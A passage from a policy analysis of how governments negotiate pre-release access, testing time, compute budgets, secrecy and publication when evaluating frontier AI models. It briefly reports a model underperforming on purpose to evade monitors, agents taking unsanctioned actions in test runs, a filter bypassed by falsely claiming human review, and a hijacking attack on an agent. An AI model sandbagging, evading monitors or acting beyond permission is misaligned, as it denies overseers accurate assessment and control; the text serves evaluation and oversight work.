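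The shallowest option on the first dimension is to give evaluators no access before release. They then have to use the commercial product, where guardrails hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave them with too few results for statistically sound conclusions.

With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers. They may also get versions with reduced safeguards, checkpoints from different stages of training, raw chains of thought and the ability to turn filters on or off. This is enough to find many jailbreaks and to estimate the upper limit of a dangerous ability. But evaluators can't try every possible request, so the results depend heavily on how they prompt the model. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

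Reading a model's chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether it cannot do a task or is holding back. This method may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors.

Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a black-box tester might need thousands of runs to measure that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities could estimate it from far fewer. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

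With white-box access, evaluators can inspect and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They can also see gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output, and retrain the model towards a goal they choose. On openly available models, researchers have used these methods to uncover harmful behaviour that testing inputs and outputs missed. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had used these methods on a closed model.

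The second dimension covers four kinds of information: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's internal evaluations, and its safety measures. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure might be a yes or no answer to whether the developer's results conflict with the evaluators' findings. A substantial disclosure would add methods, sample sizes and margins of error, and a comprehensive one would include full reports and transcripts. Evaluators who know little about the set-up can make basic mistakes, such as reading a refusal as inability when the developer had told the model not to answer.

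The third dimension, testing time, ranges from none before release to more than 20 business days. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious flaws. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a run that failed.

Strength on one dimension can partly make up for weakness on another. For example, log-probabilities help when time is short because they give steadier results from fewer runs. But a thousand pages of documents are of little use to a tester with two days, and even a complete description of the training data would leave a backdoor very hard to find from outside the model.

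Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | What evaluators get | Time | What they can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Checkpoints, reduced-safeguard versions, chain of thought, filter switches; the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), training topics, and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities and readily prompted dangerous abilities | Backdoors, rare behaviour, and abilities that need fine-tuning to bring out |
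| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses; evaluation methods and run settings | At least 20 business days | Hidden abilities that fine-tuning brings out, and weaknesses in particular safeguards | Behaviour that appears only when evaluators inspect or alter the model's internals |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Activations, gradients, custom training goals, the filters themselves; full internal reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance, with the greatest accuracy | Unknown for closed models, since nobody outside has tried it |

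The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for a step change or a launch that depends on the test results. It also suggests that developers could already provide AL2.

Drafters should copy the listed items into an agreement and not just write "AL1 access", because a developer and a government could easily read that label differently. The paper describes AL1 as leaving evaluators too little time to repeat tests or design their own, but its table gives AL1 at least 20 business days, which the paper also describes as enough for both. AL1 also includes fairly detailed information about safeguards, despite being labeled "minimal". The levels are based on public information about current practice, and the authors expect them to change.

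### The wording in the EU Code of Practice

The fullest official wording on access is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out what developers that sign must provide to the people who evaluate their models. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same things as internal teams. The Code doesn't entitle AISI or the US centre to access any model, because developers choose their evaluators, but either body could use the wording in its own agreements.

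Evaluators get "adequate access" to the model, including "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". Where appropriate, this access extends to chains of thought, activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores from which a model derives its log-probabilities). Evaluators also get the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past evaluation results. The clause on time covers designing or adapting tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Listing these stages is useful because people who plan a launch tend to count only the time spent running the tests.

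The Code also requires computing budgets that allow for long runs, several runs at once, and repeats, and engineering support to help find bugs and refusals that could make a model look less capable than it is. A separate clause requires testing to at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. A tester who only types a few questions into a model does not meet this standard if criminals would spend weeks building tools around it.

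Signatories still have a lot of room to interpret the text. The drafters did not define "adequate", and they attached "as appropriate" to the deeper forms of access, the information and the time. The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which are different standards. The developer under examination makes the first judgement of how much access is adequate, taking security risks into account. The Code gives no figure for a computing budget or a rate limit.

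The drafters give only one number, "at least 20 business days", as an example of enough time for most risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues at one point mistakenly describe this as a requirement. The drafters also did not specify when the count begins, so a developer could start it when it sends the contract, even if the login does not work until a week later.

A developer does not have to use outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, or if the developer searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. A government adapting the text could keep the lists, replace each "adequate" with a quantity, and count the testing time from the first successful test run. The 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409 is about 21 business days.

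### Days, shared connections and small budgets

In practice, testers have often had much less than four weeks. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days of access.

Time pressure seems to have grown since. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers also often had to share a single endpoint, the connection to the model. Developers cap the traffic on each endpoint, so teams sharing one quickly reach the limit. These accounts are mostly anonymous, and government testers may be treated better than private ones. But the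 test of Sonnet 4.5, which lasted less than a week, shows that a government body can also be short of time.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short testing windows and limited connections to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", Chan told Axios. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill will hesitate to complain about a slow connection. If the agreement specifies a connection speed, an official can cite it without accusing anyone of bad faith.

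A low limit on computing can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators count computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported tests that let models use many more tokens than usual. Models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed the 32-step attack on a mock company network with fewer than 30 million, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

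AISI also estimated the longest cyber task that a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a human would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this from about two hours to 14. The effect was greater for newer models, so the trend over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Officials who saw only the tests at the smaller budget would have underestimated both current ability and the speed of progress.

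Longer tasks take more tokens, roughly thousands for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for security.

More computing does not help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had already acknowledged that, when a budget is excessive, the extra tokens reveal nothing new. It is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the limit until a model stops reaching harder tasks. That point may be hard to find in cyber testing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each tenfold increase in computing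 brought roughly the same improvement, with no sign of levelling off.

A government that negotiates the testing period and the rate limit separately could end up with a larger token allowance than it has time to use. For example, AISI's comparison of computing needs included 78 cyber tasks. Giving a model five attempts at each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would use at most 19.5 billion tokens. Using all of them in four weeks of continuous running would require a rate limit of about 480,000 tokens a minute. If the developer allowed only one week, the same tests would require more than 1.9 million a minute.

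The cost depends greatly on the model. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes AISI's price of about $85 for a 100-million-token run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which would put the whole exercise at about $17,000. At Anthropic's highest list price for Claude Mythos Preview, $125 per million tokens, it would cost about $2.4 million. Crosley points out that this rate applies only to the text a model writes, so the true bill would be lower. The difference is still large enough that the agreement should state who pays.

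### What deeper access found in 2025

Two accounts from September 2025 show what evaluators can do with more generous terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, reduced-safeguard models and its internal rules on biological misuse. OpenAI also let AISI read the chain of thought of the models that monitor users, and turned off individual protections and its system for banning accounts. The two teams met about once a week from May until the launch of GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack the prototypes, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again.

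AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Some let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed its product settings to fix them. OpenAI also used the universal jailbreaks AISI had discovered to improve its monitoring. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and its attempts set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

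The US centre tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When its evaluators combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, the full attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let someone control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access had helped the centre understand how the product worked, but the centre did its attack testing on the released version. A longer testing window might have let it find the flaws before customers were exposed.

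Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Anthropic gave both bodies models with protections ranging from none to full safeguards, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the scores its filters assigned to each request. Evaluators found that they could get past a filter by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases.

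The companies wrote these accounts and had an interest in presenting the work favorably, though NIST did describe the results as concrete security improvements, and AISI welcomed both posts. Nobody ran the same tests with shallower access, so the accounts cannot show how many of the flaws a black-box tester would have missed.

OpenAI also acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access. Such flaws still matter even though real attackers lack that access, because attackers have far more time than evaluators and information about safeguards can leak. Deeper access lets a small team find in weeks flaws that outsiders might take much longer to discover.

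### Why developers limit access

Four weeks of testing is a long time to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs. The model may also change during that time, so evaluators end up testing a version the public never receives. Evaluators could instead build and debug their tests on a near-final version, then repeat the important ones on the release candidate. The developer would then have to hold the finished model for only a few days.

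Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, would go further and test models during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before its release. That would relieve the pressure on the release date, but developers would have to give testers access much earlier.

A smaller but real objection is that weekly meetings, special configurations and quick repairs take up the time of engineers who are also preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms, so that the two sides do not negotiate from scratch every time. A written annex also reduces repeated negotiation.

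The risk of theft is the strongest reason to limit the deepest forms of access. An evaluator with log-probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and design, and one with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model itself. A model with reduced safeguards could help a criminal with a cyberattack, and someone who tests for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Developers also guard against these risks with their own staff. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted checkpoints, tightened access controls and paused internal work that did not comply with its new safeguards.

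Evaluators can do much of their work through an API, using accounts that expire automatically, while the model stays on the developer's computers. A government will also have to accept security conditions in return for access. The risk of theft is a good reason to withhold activations and gradients from most testers, but it barely justifies a three-day testing window. It partly justifies rate limits, because slowing a model's output makes it harder to copy through its interface. A developer can instead guard against copying by monitoring a dedicated connection, so that several teams don't have to compete for the same capacity.

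### A sample access annex

The annex below is for a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessor; a minor update would need less. The quantities are a starting point for negotiation. The annex mostly specifies AL1 access, because a government with a fast connection, a large budget and a full four weeks will probably learn more than one with log-probabilities and three days. A government with secure facilities could add fine-tuning and log-probabilities to the third line. If a developer cannot meet a line, the two sides should write in the lower number, so that readers of the test results can see the limits the evaluators worked under.

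| Item | Sample term | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A near-final version for the first 15 business days, then the release candidate for at least 5, each with its checkpoint number and filter settings | Compare the numbers and settings with those of the released model |
| Reduced-safeguard model | A version of each checkpoint that refuses no more than 2 in 100 requests from an agreed list, with a separate switch for each filter | Run the list on the first day |
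| Reasoning and tools | Raw chain of thought for every run, and every tool that customers will have | Complete one trial run, which starts the testing window |
| Testing window | 20 business days from the trial run to release, including at least 3 to retest any late change | Record both dates |
| Rate limit | At least 1 million tokens a minute, on an endpoint that no other tester uses | Measure the speed on the first day and once a week after that |
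| Computing budget | 20 billion tokens at the developer's expense, with up to 50 million for each attempt at a cyber task | Compare both sides' usage logs |
| Documents | System prompt, list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and internal test results, 5 business days before the window opens; answers to written questions within 2 business days | Record delivery dates |
| Engineers | One engineer and one deputy who reply within 4 working hours, and a technical meeting every week | Record the time of each request and reply |

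## Agreeing on secrecy, security and publication

A developer that accepts every line of such an annex may still refuse to sign until it knows what will happen to the model and the findings. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a version with reduced safeguards would be dangerous if stolen. Yet testers often need the material that companies guard most closely. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes this as a key sticking point in talks between AI companies and evaluators.

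### Which kinds of access are risky

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is one of the few systematic attempts to weigh these risks. It draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. In total, 39 people from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity took part. The study considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, so a government has to adapt its findings. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project.

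The main result is a matrix that rates how much eight kinds of access contribute to eight risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps an attacker, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table below shows part of the matrix. A dash means the researchers gave no rating.

| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open after the test |
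|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

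Hurel and colleagues consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Prompts and answers carry some risk of theft because a rival can train a copy on a large number of a model's answers. The high rating for evaluation results matters most to a government, because its testers will hold a list of ways to get past the model's protections even if they never access the weights.

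The matrix has no separate row for reduced-safeguard models. Someone who steals a login to one does not need to bypass anything, so the ratings for ordinary prompts probably understate the danger. An agreement should require much stricter protection for that login than for an account for the commercial product.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are theoretical. None of their real examples involves a government tester. The closest is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave approved outside researchers access to the model in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. This is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's computers, but weak evidence against giving testers a temporary login.

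The study recommends a common vocabulary for levels of access, shared standards for granting and revoking it, and regular updates to the matrix as evidence from real incidents accumulates. It does not define "adequate access". Its list of controls, which assigns every technical measure to the developer and every contractual one to both sides, will be more useful to someone drafting an agreement. The developer should therefore set accounts to expire automatically rather than rely on testers to close them.

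### Where the tests run and who may run them

If testing takes place on the developer's computers, the weights stay where they are, but the developer may be able to see the tests. Its engineers could learn the questions from the usage logs, and a later model trained on those logs would score well without being any safer. Some questions may also contain weapons information that the government cannot share. The agreement should specify who at the company may read the logs and forbid training models on them.

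Testing on government computers protects the test questions but exposes the model's weights. Hurel and colleagues list trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps data sealed off even from the machine's operator, as a possible compromise. The US centre's research contract with OpenMined addresses the same problem, so this option may become more practical.

Testers can also work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this allows stronger physical security than a remote connection. However, testers on site are also more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work. The paper suggests supervising testers, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take off site.

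Classified testing lets officials use knowledge of real weapons and attacks. The US centre also brings in specialists from other departments through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Involving other departments improves the tests but increases the number of people who know about the model. An agreement should name the agencies that may take part and hold them all to the same secrecy rules.

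Classification can also prevent a developer from fixing what the testers find, because an engineer without security clearance may not be allowed to read the report. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers. A company could give the government access to a model for 30 days and learn very little from the testing. To avoid this, testers should have to write an unclassified version of every serious finding, with enough detail for an engineer to act on it.

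Developers will also ask who the testers are. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, and Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, during which testers may not take certain jobs, such as those at a rival company. A long cooling-off period would protect secrets but make recruitment harder for testing bodies that already struggle to compete with industry pay. A few months is probably a reasonable compromise, since details of an unreleased model lose much of their value once a newer one comes out.

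A developer may reasonably object to a tester who has just left a competitor. But it should have to give a security reason within a few days, because a general right to approve the team would let it exclude the people most critical of it.

### Handling results, liability and incidents

Testers' notes may contain working attack code or instructions for making a weapon. Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for storing and sending transcripts, and for destroying data afterwards. But destroying all the data would prevent AISI from comparing one year's models with the next, and would prevent anyone from investigating a problem discovered later. The parties could agree to keep scores and methods indefinitely and delete dangerous transcripts after a fixed period.

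The study also recommends a deadline, set in hours, for telling the developer about a dangerous capability, and legal protection for testers who act in good faith. Without that protection, a tester who broke through a filter as part of the test might breach the company's terms of use. The protection should not extend to someone who leaks a model or keeps a copy.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs that AISI conducted from 25 to 28 July 2026, though AISI identified no resulting harm. Agreements therefore have to protect outsiders as well as the developer's secrets. Before a test begins, both sides should agree on what the model may connect to, who will watch it, who can stop it at once, and who will warn anyone affected and how soon.

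Liability is harder to settle, because the developer built the model and the government chose to run it without its usual protections. A fair starting point would be for each side to pay for failures in what it controls. The government would be responsible for a badly isolated test network, and the developer for a known fault it had not disclosed. Secrecy clauses also need an exception for incidents. AISI published an account of the July events, but if an agreement let developers veto such accounts, the people affected might not be informed.

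### The halt in American publication

Until the summer of 2026, the US centre made some of its work public. NIST reported, for example, that in April it had evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In May, White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal revealed that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times reprinted the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

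The article relied on unnamed sources, and the White House statement it quotes does not explain the halt. Besides the new order, the sources cited a dispute over who should control model evaluation. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal also cited concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. These reasons are compatible, but the order has become a weaker explanation over time, because the White House declared the framework ready on 3 August and the Associated Press still found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

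There was at least one exception. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step attack on a mock company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was already on sale and its weights were due for release within days, so publication put no American company's secrets at risk. The published average also gave the public a useful figure for the leading American models. Governments could publish pooled results like this when a developer objects to the publication of its own scores.

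Members of both parties objected to the halt. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter dated 30 June, which argues that open findings help other researchers and cites the centre's earlier warnings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary to justify the halt and complained that the centre's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

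The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, but declined in November to produce key documents about the framework.

The centre kept testing models internally, so the halt did not end developers' cooperation. But there is no public evidence that the halt persuaded any developer to offer deeper access. The week before the Journal's report, OpenAI had called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, which suggests that the centre's public reports had not put OpenAI off.

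The American public lost the kind of disclosure that AISI makes in Britain. AISI published the result of its GPT-5.5 test and disclosed that it had been unable to verify the final safeguards. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word for this. The criticism was possible because AISI had disclosed the limits of its test.

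### Terms that private evaluators obtained

In the autumn of 2026, private evaluators negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI over similar questions. Reuters reported that both companies at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams.

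Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these categories also include certain details of model architecture. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Press accounts of these terms mention no right to delay publication.

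In return, METR accepted strict limits on what its team can see and share. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team works under binding agreements and in isolation, so that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. Anthropic generally withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but may share details when the stakes justify it.

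These are the best terms Anthropic offers. It is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower work and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms are narrower. Apollo has a team of six working within the company for four months, and will publish two reports on whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence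 for its conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can also request publication delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo faces a tighter rule on what OpenAI staff tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

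OpenAI also has more control over what the assessors find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and chooses which staff they can interview. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the details about Apollo come from Apollo's announcement. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors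 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internals during training. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but it will also publish findings.

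A developer can do more damage by controlling interviews and documents than by redacting a report. Readers can see that a passage is missing, but they can't know what an engineer would have told an assessor in an interview that never took place. A government should therefore negotiate its right to ask for evidence as carefully as its right to publish. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any request for further access unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator the reason.

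### Deciding what to keep secret

Secrecy can help testers obtain deeper access. A company is more likely to reveal a weakness if it has time to fix it before attackers read about it, and outsiders don't need the exact wording of a jailbreak. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests that a developer can also let an evaluator publish independently if it withholds its most valuable secrets and binds the people who see the rest to confidentiality. But Anthropic chose its evaluator, and a government may not get the same terms from a company that doesn't want to be tested.

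When a government publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its agreements work. If a developer cut the US centre's testing from four weeks to three days, or refused to supply a reduced-safeguard model, the public would not find out. Congress would also have trouble judging whether the centre needed more money or stronger powers.

A short public record would solve much of this problem without exposing how a model works. Published within, say, 30 days of a launch, it could list the version tested, the testing dates, the kind of access given, any planned tests the evaluators could not finish, and whether the developer fixed the serious problems. It should also state whether redactions changed what readers can conclude. METR already does something similar in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where the reviewers try to mark every conclusion that depends on non-public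 evidence, including five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report.

The agreement should specify in advance what this record will contain and allow publication to be delayed only for the time needed to repair a flaw. Both the developer and the testing body should have the right to publish the agreed text, because the American halt shows that officials can silence a testing body after the agreements are in place. In that case, a developer with permission could still release the record.

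## How access comes to depend on particular people

Even a non-binding agreement with good terms does not by itself give government testers access to a model. Before each launch, someone at the developer has to propose outside testing, get it approved and find engineers to set it up. Someone in government has to hear about the launch early enough to have a team ready.

### How a promise becomes a working login

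People running a launch have little reason to invite government testers, who may find a problem that delays the release. If no contract requires the test, an employee who believes in outside testing, most likely on the safety or policy team, has to argue for it. That employee must then tell an outsider the launch date and hand over a version of the model that could do harm if it leaked. This is much easier with someone who has kept secrets before and reports problems without causing a panic. Access that depends on trust between particular people, with no written procedure, is called relationship-based access.

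Much of what two such people know may not be in any file. They discuss the launch date by phone, because companies guard it closely and often move it. They settle which tests to run and which filters to turn off. They give each other assurances, such as that the institute will warn the company two days before publishing, or that the company will send a second checkpoint if the model changes late. They also know which executive can approve a reduced-safeguard model and which security manager to persuade first.

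Suppose the company's contact resigns on the day testing is due to begin. The successor finds a memorandum promising cooperation and some friendly emails. The security team asks who approved a version of the model without filters, and nobody can say. If getting approval again takes eight days, evaluators who expected four weeks can still do most of their work, but those who expected one week, which is closer to what AISI has sometimes had, have no time to test before release.

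Access probably suffers more when the company's contact leaves than when the government's does. If the company's contact leaves, the government loses its advocate inside the company and may not know that a model is coming. If the government's contact leaves, the developer still knows its launch date and can contact the institute if it wants the test to happen.

### The case for relationships

People have good reasons to rely on personal relationships for access. Two people who trust each other can quickly rearrange a test when a launch date moves, and they can share information that no drafter would have thought to list in an agreement. An engineer might mention a half-understood fault that could turn out to matter, for example, which a contract can't ensure even if it requires weekly meetings. After working with the British and American testers, Anthropic argued that sustained collaboration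 lets outside teams build expertise in a system and find more complex weaknesses than they would in a single evaluation.

Engineers may find it easier to admit weaknesses to AISI's evaluators because the institute has no power to block a launch. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs on 13 October 2026 that the institute does not say yes or no to any model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

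British officials have explained the institute's access in different ways. Adam Beaumont, its director at the time, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that developers keep cooperating because the evaluations are "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk" (Beaumont, 2025). In October 2026, reporters asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about access to frontier models, and he pointed to a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust, according to The Indian Express. Beaumont's explanation is more reassuring, because the institute's reputation for good testing can outlast any director, whereas the relationship Narayan described depends on another government, whose officials also change.

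The results have sometimes been good. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before their release.

### Fragility, secrecy and tact

Relationships can also go bad, as Anthropic's with the White House did in June 2026. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the dispute that took the company's newest models offline partly to personality clashes. A source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that the two sides "just speak in different languages". But the White House said it had first threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity tied to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Personal contact helped repair the damage. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Susie Wiles,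 the White House chief of staff, who does not usually handle AI policy, helped reopen communication with the company after hearing the Treasury secretary's concerns about Mythos and the banks.

Informal arrangements are also hard for outsiders to check. In March 2026, an MP asked what the government knew about AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI is testing or has received, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Seven months later, Narayan announced that AISI had access to Gemini 4 Argon. If ministers disclose access when it is going well and decline to comment at other times, Parliament will learn of problems late or from the press.

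Testers who rely on goodwill also have a reason to be tactful. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and voice their worries about new systems in private, according to Mint. Many of them would like more government intervention. Secrecy rules explain some of this silence, and outsiders cannot tell how much comes from fear of losing access. The institute does sometimes publish awkward facts. For instance, it disclosed that it could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and it still received OpenAI's next major model.

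### Departures at the US centre

The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Her departure also left the international network of AI safety institutes without a chair. It had none until that July, when members elected Oliver Ilott, then AISI's director, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

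In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Having worked at two of the most important companies, Burns probably knew whom to call there. He moved across the country and gave up equity in Anthropic to take the job, but lasted four days, Tom's Hardware reported. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* summarises. The administration was then in open dispute with the company. A Commerce official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided to go in a different direction. The accounts differ on whether Burns had properly started, but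 in both the appointment was too short for him to have arranged anything with a developer.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall was in charge when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May, and resigned in July after three months in the job. A department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). If so, the three companies signed their agreements while the centre had a temporary director.

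Arvind Raman became acting director while continuing to head NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November that they still had not.

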